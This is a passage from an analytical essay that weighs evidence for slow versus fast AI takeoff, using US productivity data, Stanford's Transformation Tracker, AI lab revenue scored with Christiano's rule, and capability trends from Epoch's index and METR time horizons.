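Brynjolfsson explains the timing with a *J-curve*. When a major technology arrives, companies first spend heavily on equipment and on reorganizing their work, which hides the early gains. Productivity takes off later, in what Brynjolfsson calls the harvest phase. He cautioned that confirming the trend would take several more periods of sustained growth. Stephen Brown of the consultancy Capital Economics saw supporting evidence in information and communication technology, where output had risen while employment fell. By contrast, Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, found no sign of AI in the figures for employment, productivity or inflation.

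Later data have weakened Brynjolfsson's case. Ma's article cites an estimate that output was growing at a 3.7% rate in the fourth quarter of 2025, but the current official figure, shown in Brown's chart, is 0.2%. Used Car News' *Productivity Increased in Q4* reports that the Bureau of Labor Statistics now puts productivity growth for 2025 at 2.1%, or 2.5% from the fourth quarter of 2024 to the fourth quarter of 2025. The first official estimate for the year was 2.2%, down from 3.0% in 2024, according to CME Group's data summary, *US*.

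The newest US productivity figures are good but not extraordinary. Productivity rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, with output up 3.7% and hours worked up only 0.1%, according to Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Quarterly figures are volatile, and the increase over the whole year was 2.1% (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*). Productivity growth has averaged 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% from 2007 to 2019. Manufacturing productivity grew at a rate of only 0.3% in the latest quarter, so there is no sign in manufacturing of the physical acceleration that Cotra proposed watching for.

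American productivity has clearly improved since the 2010s, but the timing is a poor fit for AI as the cause. Batten, in *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell*, dates the pickup to the beginning of 2023, a few weeks after the release of ChatGPT, when hardly any company could have reorganized its work around AI. AI then became far more capable between 2024 and 2026, but productivity growth did not rise with it. AI may well account for a growing part of the improvement, but the totals don't show this.

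Even Brynjolfsson's original figure of 2.7% annual productivity growth would be modest by the standard of the output check. At that rate, output would double in 26 years if hours worked stayed constant.

### Stanford's Takeoff Tracker

Brynjolfsson's laboratory also runs a broader test, described in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*. The laboratory launched it as the Takeoff Tracker and has since renamed it the Transformation Tracker. It builds on a 2021 paper by the Nobel laureate William Nordhaus, who defined an economic singularity as a boundary beyond which improvements in computing and AI make growth rise ever faster. Nordhaus proposed six signs that it was approaching:

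- Capital, such as machines and software, can easily replace labor.
- Productivity growth rises.
- Capital receives a rising share of income.
- The amount of capital per unit of output rises.
- Information technology makes up a rising share of capital.
- More productivity growth escapes the standard accounts.

Nordhaus concluded at the time that the singularity was not near. The Stanford team tracks productivity growth, capital's share of income and information technology's share of capital. It leaves out the ease of replacing labor and unrecorded productivity growth because both are hard to measure regularly. It also omits capital per unit of output, which could move in either direction. This ratio might rise if companies accumulate equipment before it produces much, but it should eventually fall in an automated economy as each unit of capital produces more.

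The team added further indicators, for a total of twelve. Two of them use the *network-adjusted capital share*, which is the part of each dollar spent on a product that ultimately pays for capital instead of labor, all the way down the supply chain. At 100%, machines would be making more machines without any human work. These were the ratings on July 1, 2026:

| Indicator | Why AI-driven growth would raise it | Evidence |
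|---|---|---|
| Output growth | Labor no longer limits production. | Neutral |
| Total factor productivity growth (output growth that extra labor and capital don't explain) | The whole economy becomes more efficient. | Neutral |
| Labor productivity growth | Machines replace hours of human work. | Neutral |
| Real interest rates | People who expect to be richer save less, and capital earns more. | Mild |
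| Capital's share of income | Owners of machines receive what workers used to earn. | Strong |
| Network-adjusted capital share, electronics | Making computers takes less labor. | Neutral |
| Highest network-adjusted capital share of any sector | Some sector comes close to reproducing itself. | Neutral |
| Information equipment as a share of business equipment | Companies shift towards computers and chips. | Mild |
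| Software as a share of software and research capital | Software becomes more important. | Mild |
| Software and research as a share of business capital | Intellectual property becomes more important. | Strong |
| Growth in primary energy use | Automated production needs energy. | Neutral |
| Growth in electricity generation | Data centers and other machines need power. | Mild |

To rate each indicator, the team fits a straight-line trend to data that typically run from 1997 to 2019, allowing deviations from the trend to persist from one period to the next. It then simulates many possible values for the years after 2019, with the trend held flat at its 2010 level, and compares the latest year's actual average with the simulated values. An average at or above the 95th percentile counts as strong evidence of an AI-driven transformation, and one between the 80th and 95th counts as mild evidence.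 An average at or below the 20th percentile counts as evidence against it.

By chance alone, about 20% of the twelve indicators, or between two and three, should rate as mild or strong. Six do, but several of the indicators overlap. Holding the trend flat at its 2010 level also has a large effect, because an indicator that was rising before 2019 can rate as strong simply by continuing to rise. The team says that both strong indicators are continuing upward trends that began before generative AI. Workers' share of output fell to 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947, but this also continues a longer decline.

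Real interest rates are harder to interpret. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab rated them neutral in the tracker's original June version and mild by July. Higher rates could mean investors expect much faster growth. But the IMF has linked the year's tighter financial conditions to inflation and public spending as well as enthusiasm for technology, so the rise is only weak evidence about AI.

Output growth and both measures of productivity growth remain neutral, including the measure Brynjolfsson had based his claim on a few months earlier. The capital share in electronics is flat or falling slightly, so there is no sign that the industry that makes AI's hardware needs less human labor. Overall, companies are buying more information technology while the economy grows much as before. The team concludes that "we see no decisive evidence of transformation at present."

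### Jones's case for modest growth

Stanford economist Charles Jones thinks this pattern could continue for a long time. According to Conversable Economist, he expects AI to keep improving very quickly and to be perhaps the most transformative technology of the modern era. Yet American income per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1870, and electrification, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics and the internet did not change that long-run rate. A desktop computer now has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its users' productivity has not risen nearly as much.

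Jones explains this with *weak links*. The space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 because cold had made some rubber seals brittle, even though its other parts were sound. In the same way, the tasks that AI cannot do will limit how much the economy gains from the tasks it can do. Software accounts for only about 2% of the American economy, so even an infinite supply of free software would raise output by a limited amount. In one illustrative calculation, AI replaces all cognitive labor, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, and output rises by only 19%.

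That result depends heavily on how well plentiful inputs can stand in for scarce ones. In a standard economic model, making a share *s* of inputs unlimited multiplies output by

(1 − *s*)<sup>−*σ*/(1 − *σ*)</sup>

where *σ*, a number between 0 and 1, measures how easily one input can substitute for another. With *s* = 0.5, a *σ* of 0.2 gives a factor of 1.19, the same as Jones's 19%. A *σ* of 0.5 gives a factor of 2, which is a full doubling of output from the same automation. If that happened within four years, it would meet Christiano's definition. With the 19% gain, even a four-year rollout on top of 3% normal growth would bring growth to only about 7.6% a year. Substitution between capital and labor is also one of the quantities that the Stanford team found too difficult to track, so current data do not settle which case is closer to the truth.

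The historical argument is also limited because the 2% trend covers about 150 years in one country, whereas the estimates AI Impacts used show that world growth has accelerated greatly over the long run. Steady growth since 1870 is good evidence that a technology that helps people work won't change the growth rate, but weaker evidence about a technology that might replace people in most work, including research.

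Jones and Brynjolfsson disagree less than they seem to. A few years of 2.7% productivity growth would fall within the fluctuations around Jones's trend, and Brynjolfsson's figures concern a revival in productivity, far short of explosive growth. The 2026 data fit Jones better so far, but they come from a period when AI has replaced only a small part of cognitive labor. They can't yet test what Jones expects to happen when AI replaces nearly all of it.

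### Why output may lag behind capability

The economist Tyler Cowen reached a similar conclusion by different reasoning. In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (Cowen 2025), he guesses that AI will raise annual growth by half a percentage point, which would shorten the doubling time of world output from about 23 years to 20. Although both men call their takeoffs slow, Cowen's is far slower than Christiano's and would fail the output check for decades.

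One of Cowen's reasons is that sectors with slow productivity growth tend to take up a larger share of the economy over time. As manufactured goods become cheaper, people spend a larger share of their money on health care, education and government. Suppose that AI-intensive industries make up 10% of spending and grow by 30% a year, while everything else grows by 2%. Total growth is 4.8%. If falling prices reduce those industries' share to 5%, total growth drops to 3.4%, even though AI is improving as fast as before. Cowen also expects the slow sectors to be poor at adopting AI, and points to university faculty senates as an example.

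Bottlenecks add to the delay. If AI produced ten times as many good ideas for drugs, the number of new medicines would still depend on how quickly regulators approved them. Energy shortages and workers who dislike AI could also slow progress. Cowen also argues that people will often be the weakest part of a team that includes AI, so a smarter model will add little to what the team achieves. New technologies usually spread more slowly than even well-informed observers expect. Electricity arguably took up to forty years, though Cowen thinks AI will spread faster than that.

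These arguments are strong for AI that works alongside people. They are weaker if AI can take over the human part of the work, because slow human colleagues would no longer be a bottleneck, although permits, construction times and limited energy still would be. Someone could therefore accept everything Cowen says about 2025 and still expect growth to rise sharply later, when AI and robots can do most jobs from start to finish.

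Some benefits of AI also never enter the statistics, because many people use it for free, but they are too small to account for anything close to 9% growth. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that by early 2026 the *consumer surplus* from generative AI in the United States, the value users receive beyond what they pay, was $172 billion a year. That is about half a percent of the country's output, which exceeds $30 trillion. Since the surplus built up over several years, counting all of it would have raised annual growth by perhaps 0.2 percentage points. Even that comparison is generous, because other goods have a consumer surplus that output leaves out too.

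### The reading in late 2026

World output is growing too slowly to pass the check. Its annual growth of 3.1% is well below the 4.4% needed to double in sixteen years and the 9.1% needed to double in eight, and the forecast for 2027 is almost the same. American growth and productivity are somewhat better than in the 2010s, but construction accounts for part of the growth, and the rest is still within the normal range.

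This result should barely change anyone's odds between slow and fast takeoff, since ordinary growth at this stage fits both Christiano's view and Yudkowsky's. Jones and Cowen would expect ordinary growth even with very capable AI. Apart from the problems with output as a measure, the check is early if the one-year doubling of world output is a decade away.

It is much less early if the one-year doubling is close. If that doubling began in January 2030, the four-year doubling of a slow takeoff would already have to be under way. If growth in 2026 and 2027 matched the IMF's forecasts, the world economy would then have to grow by about 37% a year in 2028 and 2029. If the one-year doubling began in January 2031 instead, growth would have to average about 25% a year from 2028 to 2030. Each further year of 3% growth delays the earliest possible slow takeoff by roughly another year.

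## Checking AI revenue

AI revenue can grow a hundredfold before it visibly affects world output, so a slow takeoff should show up in revenue first. In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, the two leading companies that mainly sell general AI, together earn about $130 billion a year. That is about 0.12% of the world economy, but their share would have been a small fraction of that three years earlier.

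Christiano's 2023 rule converts revenue into odds. It counts how many of the six tenfold steps between $10 million and $10 trillion a year revenue has passed without a sudden leap. Revenue of *R* has passed *k* = log<sub>10</sub>(*R* / $10 million) of those steps, and the likelihood ratio in favor of slow takeoff is

6 / (6 − *k*)

Each further step therefore shifts the odds more than the one before.

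### Scoring the revenue of 2026

OpenAI told investors that its revenue rose nearly 50% in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Anthropic, which publishes its figures in the prospectus for its planned stock market listing, had revenue of $17 billion in the same quarter, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier (Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026) puts the company's annualized revenue at $81 billion at the end of October. Slashdot's *Fears Over OpenAI Missing Revenue Targets Prompt Tech Sell-Off* (2026), quoting the *Guardian*, puts OpenAI's at $50 billion at the end of November.

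| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | $17 billion | $27 billion |
| Growth since the second quarter | nearly 50% | 47% | about 48% |
| Third quarter multiplied by four | $40 billion | $68 billion | $108 billion |
| Latest annualized revenue | $50 billion | $81 billion | $131 billion |

At $131 billion, *k* is 4.1 and the ratio is 3.2. Someone who started at two to one for slow takeoff would now be at 6.4 to one, or about 86%. Anyone who had already counted the first $1 billion should multiply their odds by only 2.1, because 3.2 already includes the factor of 1.5 for that step.

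The total leaves out many smaller companies and Google, whose Gemini revenue is hard to separate from the rest of its business. Even if the missing companies earned another $131 billion, doubling the total, the ratio would rise only to 3.8, because the rule uses a logarithmic scale, on which a doubling is less than a third of a tenfold increase.

In 2023 Christiano also guessed that general AI was on track to earn $10 billion a year within two or three years, "if not faster". Anthropic alone earned more than that in the second quarter of 2026. It should earn about $54 billion over the calendar year if it keeps up its October pace, and OpenAI should earn up to $36 billion, assuming that its first quarter was no better than its second. Together that is roughly $90 billion, about nine times what Christiano guessed for 2026, the later end of his range.

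He also said at the time that it was easy to see how the technology of 2023 could earn $10 billion to $100 billion a year without any further progress. Someone who agreed with him then would have expected revenue in that range before long, unless a leap came first. For that person, most of the growth since 2023 was likely under either hypothesis, so it is weaker evidence and the right factor is smaller than 2.1.

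### What the fast view predicts about revenue

Byrnes objected to the rule on the grounds that a belief in fast takeoff implies no forecast for ordinary AI software. Byrnes also thought no reasonable person would have expected the AI market to stop growing below $1 billion, so passing that level tested nothing. The translation industry alone was said to earn $60 billion a year, and tourists were already using machine translation in the 1990s, even though it was poor. The disagreement was about whether AI would go on to earn as much as the whole present economy.

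Christiano replied that it wasn't obvious beforehand that an AI trained to imitate human behavior could handle customer support, write marketing copy or help software engineers. Byrnes agreed that anyone surprised by these abilities should change their mind about them. Beyond that, he saw little to learn from revenue of $1 billion, which was tiny compared with an information technology industry worth over $1 trillion.

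Another participant explained how someone could believe in fast takeoff without a dollar figure in mind. Such a person divides thinking into a weak kind, which current AI can do, and a strong kind that leads to general intelligence. They would change their mind if they saw AI do the strong kind, but not because the weak kind sold well. Christiano answered that people who made this distinction had generally been surprised by what language models could do, and he asked for a description of the tasks the weak kind could not do.

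The doubtful step in Christiano's rule is spreading the limit on weaker AI's impact evenly over the six tenfold ranges. Nothing in the fast view implies this, and the score depends heavily on it. Christiano himself offered to extend the range to $100 trillion, which lowers the ratio, and a limit between $1 trillion and $10 trillion would leave it at 1 so far:

| Annual revenue of general AI | Ratio if the limit lies between $10 million and $10 trillion | Ratio if it lies between $10 million and $100 trillion | Ratio if it lies between $1 trillion and $10 trillion |
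|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1 |
| $131 billion | 3.2 | 2.4 | 1 |
| $1 trillion | 6 | 3.5 | 1 |
| $3 trillion | 11.5 | 4.6 | 1.9 |

Even the first column gives only modest evidence. Christiano pointed out that ten doublings of the odds would take someone from 99.9% confidence down to 50%, so people can't keep ignoring a doubling every few years. A ratio of 3.2 is less than two doublings, so someone who was 99.9% sure of a fast takeoff should still be 99.7% sure.

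Low revenue can also be evidence that AI is still weak. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that if AI really matched human knowledge workers, who earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, companies would gladly spend trillions on it. He expected few delays, because a company can start another copy of a proven model far more easily than it can hire a good employee. Patel put the laboratories' revenue at four orders of magnitude below that level. His estimate was loose, but the gap has narrowed, and $30 trillion in wages is now about 230 times the two companies' revenue. If he is right about how quickly companies would adopt such AI, the models of 2026 still can't replace most knowledge workers, and a slow takeoff still has an intermediate stage to pass through.

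### How steep growth can make a takeoff fast

Christiano accepted that, under his rule, evidence from before the leap could never favor fast takeoff. Each time AI revenue passes another level without a leap, the rule makes fast takeoff slightly less likely. But the speed of revenue growth can count against slow takeoff as he defined it.

The post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* argued that AI could develop gradually yet barely affect world output until just before it became transformative. In a comment, Christiano replied with a simple model in which AI is a perfect substitute for human work, so total output is the sum of what humans and AI produce.

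Let human output stay at 1, and let AI output *A* multiply by *g* each year. Total output is 1 + *A* now and 1 + *gA* a year later. It doubles in that year if

1 + *gA* = 2(1 + *A*), which gives *A* = 1/(*g* − 2)

If *g* is 2 or less, output never doubles within a year. If *g* is 3, the doubling year starts when AI produces as much as humans do. Four years earlier, AI output was 1/81 of human output, so total output has grown from 1.01 to 2 times human output over those four years. That is slightly less than a doubling, and a little growth in human output is enough to complete it. If *g* is 5, the doubling year starts when AI output is only a third of human output. Total output has then risen by only a third in four years, so the takeoff counts as fast.

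In the third column below, human output is constant, as in the equation. In the last column, it grows by 3% a year, close to the world economy's current growth rate.

| Yearly growth of AI output | AI output when the doubling year starts (human output = 1) | Total output compared with four years earlier | The same, with 3% human growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 2.00 | 2.85 times | 3.13 times |
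| 3-fold | 1.00 | 1.98 times | 2.19 times |
| 3.2-fold | 0.83 | 1.82 times | 2.02 times |
| 4.7-fold | 0.37 | 1.37 times | 1.53 times |
| 5-fold | 0.33 | 1.33 times | 1.49 times |
| 8-fold | 0.17 | 1.17 times | 1.31 times |

The dividing line between a slow and a fast takeoff is AI output growing just under threefold a year if human output is constant, or about 3.2-fold if human output grows 3%. Benjamin Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of the leading AI companies other than Google grew 3.2-fold in 2024, almost exactly at the dividing line, then 4.7-fold in 2025, and at a rate of eightfold a year in early 2026. If AI output grew as fast as this revenue and kept up either the 2025 or the early 2026 rate, the takeoff would be fast by Christiano's definition.

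The revenue rule can therefore contradict the definition it is meant to help with. At eightfold growth, AI would produce roughly $18 trillion a year before the doubling year began. That is above Christiano's $10 trillion maximum for the fast view, so the rule would have excluded a fast takeoff by then. But world output would have grown by only 17% to 31% in four years. AI would go from $131 billion to $18 trillion in a little over two years, too quickly for the rest of the economy to show much sign of it.

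High AI revenue makes it less likely that a single laboratory will surprise the world before AI has had much effect on it. Steep revenue growth, however, makes it less likely that the world will have several years of visibly faster economic growth before the most extreme year.

Christiano thought several features of the real economy would make takeoff slower than in the model. The most important is complementarity, which means that humans and AI produce more together than the sum of what they could produce apart. AI then raises output well before it can replace people, which spreads the growth over more years. One form of complementarity arises because AI can handle short tasks before long ones, and Christiano gave perhaps a 30% chance that this form would be enough to make takeoff clearly slow. AI research also needs computers and large training runs, so doubling the labor would not double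 the results. And part of AI's growth comes from rapidly rising investment, which becomes harder to sustain as the sums get larger.

Other features would make it faster. Only a small minority of people work on AI research, but a large share of AI systems might. Progress could then speed up once AI does the work of millions of people, long before it does the work of billions. Each additional AI worker may also become more valuable as the technology improves, in which case *g* itself would rise shortly before the transformation.

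The main dispute is over the degree of complementarity. One reader replied that it is low enough to ignore, in which case the model needs no adjustment for it and implies a fast takeoff at recent growth rates. In Jones's weak-links account, the tasks AI can't do limit the value of those it can, which implies high complementarity. It must be high at present, since today's AI mostly works alongside people, but nobody knows how much would remain once AI could do whole jobs.

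After weighing all this, Christiano raised his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to between 40% and 50%. Nearly all of that probability was for takeoffs that would only narrowly count as fast, and he gave less than 10% to a sudden leap of the kind Yudkowsky described. A narrowly fast takeoff would still come after years of large and growing AI revenue, so people would have had much of the warning expected from a slow one.

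### Double counting, outside money and price cuts

Adding up the revenue of every company in the AI business would count the same money several times. Suppose a customer pays $100 for a coding tool, and the toolmaker pays an AI laboratory $70 for the model behind it. The laboratory pays a cloud company $50 for computing, and the cloud company spends $30 on chips. Together the four companies report $250 of revenue, although the customer spent only $100. The $131 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic avoids most of this repeated counting because it leaves out cloud companies and chipmakers.

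Revenue can also understate AI's output, because a company that uses its own model to improve its own products may record no AI sale. Christiano suggested that the cost of running AI might be a more reliable measure, since revenue depends on which transactions take place between separate firms.

Amazon and Alphabet own large stakes in Anthropic and sell it computing power. Ehsan points out that part of what they invest therefore comes back to them as cloud revenue. Amazon's cloud revenue rose 39% to $46 billion in the third quarter, but the company does not disclose how much came from Anthropic. This makes cloud revenue poor evidence of demand from final customers. Anthropic's own sales are better evidence, if customers would still buy at prices that covered the costs.

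That is far from certain for OpenAI. It had an operating loss of about $10.9 billion in the third quarter, according to GameBusiness.jp's *OpenAI、四半期売上高が初の100億ドル突破、年換算500億ドルに。企業向けAIが牽引* (2026), so it spent about $2.09 for every dollar it earned. Investors are therefore paying for a large part of the expansion, though the loss does not show that OpenAI loses money on each sale, since some of the spending presumably went to research on future models. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that the company "remains far off from profitability".

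Anthropic is much closer to covering its costs. It had an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third, when it spent $5 billion on short-term computing, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Most of its $23.3 billion net loss is an accounting charge, recorded because its convertible notes, loans that can turn into shares, had become more valuable.

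The larger risk is Anthropic's spending commitments, which total about $895 billion, or eleven times its annualized revenue. Most of the money is for computing and infrastructure. Anthropic can meet these commitments only if its revenue keeps growing or investors and lenders keep supplying money. Like data center spending, the commitments show only what the company expects from AI.

Price cuts distort revenue in the other direction. If a company halves its price and customers buy three times as much, revenue rises by 50% while the amount of AI work triples. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's third-quarter revenue growth by about $600 million. Without them, revenue would have grown by about 52% instead of 47%, so the distortion is still small for Anthropic.

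Annualized revenue also needs care. Anthropic multiplies usage fees from the latest 28 days by 13, then adds monthly subscription fees multiplied by 12. One busy month can push the figure up, and it can include payments from customers who Anthropic later finds broke its rules. Actual third-quarter revenue multiplied by four is $68 billion, well below the $81 billion annualized figure a month later. Most of the difference is probably real growth, since revenue was still rising during the quarter.

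None of these corrections would change the score much. Removing a third of the $131 billion would lower the ratio from 3.2 to 2.9. The corrections matter more for the growth model, where the answer depends on whether growth is threefold or fivefold.

### Why revenue growth slowed in late 2026

Growth as fast as Anthropic's seldom lasts. A commenter on *the tables have turned on ai sceptics*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites data on fast-growing software companies, whose growth rates tend to fall by a third to a half each time their revenue doubles. Anthropic's revenue grew by roughly 800% in 2025. Growth then rose to more than 1,100% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, even though revenue doubled more than three times over that year. Few companies manage this with a single successful product. The acceleration suggests that each generation of models was useful for substantially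 more work than the last, as the continuity camp expected of AI on the way to a transformation.

A skeptic in the same discussion objected to extending the curve without explaining what causes it. Anthropic's annualized revenue had risen 300-fold in three years, from $100 million to $30 billion. At that rate, it would reach $9 trillion in another three years and $2.7 quadrillion, about 24 times the present world economy, three years after that. The skeptic argued that useful but narrow AI, or an investment bubble, could explain the growth so far equally well. Another participant replied that revenue of $1 trillion to $3 trillion would be fairly strong evidence of AGI if it was still growing strongly.

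Around May 2026 the skeptic offered to bet that Anthropic's annualized revenue would not reach $125 billion by the end of the year, the level the earlier trend implied. It was $81 billion at the end of October. If it keeps growing at October's rate of 14% a month, it will reach about $105 billion by the end of December, so the skeptic will probably be right.

The slowdown is clear in the quarterly figures. Anthropic's revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third. Compounded over a year, the first rate would multiply revenue by 35 and the second by 4.6. The company warns investors that growth in its annualized revenue will slow further, possibly sharply. OpenAI's business revenue doubled in the third quarter, but the company's annualized revenue at the end of November was about the same as two months earlier. It was also almost a fifth below OpenAI's internal forecast for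 the fourth quarter.

Meanwhile, the evaluation group METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

Total growth sped up partly because Anthropic was catching up with OpenAI. Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, compared with three- to fourfold for OpenAI, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's share of it increased. Todd recognized early in 2026 that this could end once Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI and had fewer customers left to win from it. Anthropic is now well ahead, and its growth has fallen close to the two companies' combined growth rate in 2025.

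A shortage of computing power also limits how much the companies can sell. Todd thought Anthropic's revenue could not keep growing as fast as it did in early 2026, when it tripled in three months, because there were too few chips to serve that many customers. The company's purchases of expensive short-term computing fit this explanation. If supply is the limit, slower revenue growth is weak evidence of what the models can do, and growth may pick up again as new data centers open.

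OpenAI's stall seems to have a more specific cause. According to the *Guardian*, the *Wall Street Journal* attributed it mostly to the lackluster debut of GPT-6.2. Customers may have found that the new model was not enough of an improvement for their own work, or may have moved to competitors. Anthropic's revenue was still growing by 14% a month in October, so demand for AI as a whole had not stopped growing.

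Benchmarks may also have improved faster than AI's usefulness at work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of tasks AI can do, as estimated from benchmarks, with the length of tasks it handles inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimates are 33 times as long as the tasks at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google, and Naam finds that the gap is widening. Because customers pay for finished work, a widening gap could let test scores rise faster while revenue growth slows. This challenges the idea of a takeoff more seriously than a chip shortage does, because more chips would not close the gap.

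Price cuts account for only about five percentage points of the fall in Anthropic's quarterly growth. That leaves most of the fall to be explained by the end of catching up, limited computing power and weaker demand than the benchmarks would suggest, and the available figures don't show how much each of these contributed.

The slowdown matters more for the growth model than another $10 billion of revenue. The two companies' combined revenue grew at a rate of about 4.8-fold a year in the third quarter, on the fast side of the line. In October, with Anthropic up 14% and OpenAI flat, the rate was about 2.6-fold, on the slow side. One month is too little to establish a trend, but if AI output kept growing 2.6-fold a year from $131 billion, the one-year doubling would begin around 2034, after a clear four-year doubling.

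That path requires most of a decade without superintelligence, which Christiano no longer counts on. In an interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers did not slow down. Even if revenue grew eightfold in that year, it would reach only about $1 trillion, far short of the tens of trillions he had expected before superintelligence.

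## Checking capability trends for jumps

Test results measure what AI models can do more directly than revenue, which also depends on prices, chip shortages and customers' budgets. Two series cover most of the period from 2023 to 2026. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score, and METR's time horizons measure how long a task an AI can complete. On central estimates, neither series contains a jump worth much more than half a year of progress, but both began rising faster in 2024.

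### How to measure a jump

The calculation in AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* comes down to one line:

jump = (new result − last result) / earlier progress per year − years since the last result

Suppose a series stood at 600 five years ago, had been rising by 2 units a year, and now reaches 800. The 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old pace. It took five, so the jump is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a jump substantial if it is at least ten years and large if it is at least a hundred.

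Those thresholds suit technologies with long histories but are too coarse for AI. The best ECI score now rises by about 14 points a year, so a ten-year jump would be 140 points in a single release, almost four times the total gain since September 2024. A jump's importance for takeoff depends on how much warning it removes. Christiano expected years to pass between AI that transforms the world and far stronger AI. A jump equal to two or three years of progress could eliminate that gap, while one of a few months would leave most of it.

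A trend can also bend, meaning progress becomes permanently faster without a sudden gain. In the invented scores below, both series start on a trend of 8 points a year. After year 1, one gains an extra 8 points once, and the other doubles its pace to 16 points a year.

| Year | Old trend | One-off jump | Bend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 108 | 108 | 108 |
| 2 | 116 | 124 | 124 |
| 3 | 124 | 132 | 140 |
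| 4 | 132 | 140 | 156 |

After the jump, the series stays one year ahead of the old trend, while after the bend its lead grows from one year to two and then three. The scores are identical in year 2, so we can't tell from one surprisingly good model which has happened.

The continuity camp ruled out large jumps but expected trends to bend upward, since Christiano's definition requires growth to speed up and a feedback loop should make capability trends steeper too. A bend can also be dangerous. If the pace rose tenfold, the next year would bring ten years of progress at the old pace, and Yudkowsky's uranium pile can run out of control without a jump.

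### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI has to compare models that took different tests. In the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), each model has an ability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a steepness *α*. The predicted score is

score = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*α*(*C* − *D*)</sup>)

With *α* = 1, a model scores 50% if its ability equals the benchmark's difficulty, 73% if its ability is one unit higher, and 88% if it is two units higher. The research group Epoch AI finds the values that best fit all the scores, then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150.

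The best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, according to Epoch AI, which warns that the pre-2023 data are highly uncertain. The change roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and with heavier use of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. OpenAI did not release the first reasoning models until September 2024, so either the April date is a few months too early or something else started the speed-up.

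The step from o1-mini in September 2024 to o1 in December is a good test of the formula. The score rose by 6.0 points in just over three months. At the old pace of 8 points a year, that is nine months of progress, so the jump was about six months. Measured against the faster trend of 14 points a year that Epoch AI later fitted to reasoning models, it shrinks to two:

| From | To | Points gained | Months passed | Months of progress at 14 points a year | Difference in months |
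|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini, September 2024 | o1, December 2024 | 6.0 | 3.2 | 5.2 | +2.0 |
| o1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | 2.0 | 3.4 | 1.7 | −1.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3, April 2025 | 2.4 | 0.5 | 2.1 | +1.6 |
| o3 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 6.9 | 7.1 | 5.9 | −1.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 20.0 | 11.7 | 17.2 | +5.5 |

The last two rows span several releases, so they show the average pace rather than single jumps. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) note in *The Epoch Brief* that Fable 5.2's score of 174 is above the earlier trend for reasoning models, but caution that it is only one data point. The previous record, GPT-6 Astra's 169, also came early, since the 14-point line would not have reached it until mid-December 2026. AI Impacts starts a new trend once two results in a row have broken the old one. A second bend may therefore have begun, but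 a lead of a few points is small compared with the uncertainty. For example, Epoch gives Astra only a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curve shapes, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. The researchers fitted each curve to the earlier data and checked how well it predicted later models' results. For the ECI, the time horizons and an index of mathematics tests, two separate straight lines predicted best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning line starts higher and is two to three times as steep, so capabilities jumped slightly in 2024 and then improved faster. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the data can't rule out a slope that is still rising.

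The bend in the frontier trend was also not shared by all companies at the time. In a November 2026 comment on the running page *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist (2024) argued that only OpenAI's models sped up in 2024. They then overtook the others and became the frontier, and Anthropic's models sped up similarly in late 2025. Each company has so far doubled its pace once, which looks more like the adoption of a new training method than like progress that keeps accelerating.

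Part of the 2024 bend may come from the tests. Many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared at about the same time as reasoning models. If the newer tests separate strong models more sharply than the older ones, the same improvement in ability can produce a larger rise in the index.

### METR's time horizons

METR measures AI against people's working time. Software engineers attempt each task, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. It then fits a curve for each model:

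log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* − *b* log<sub>2</sub> *t*

Here *p* is the probability that the model completes a task that takes people *t* minutes, and *a* and *b* are numbers that METR estimates from the results. The *time horizon*, 2<sup>*a*/*b*</sup> minutes, is the task length at which *p* is 50%. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) puts the horizon of GPT-4, a 2023 model, at about 4 minutes.

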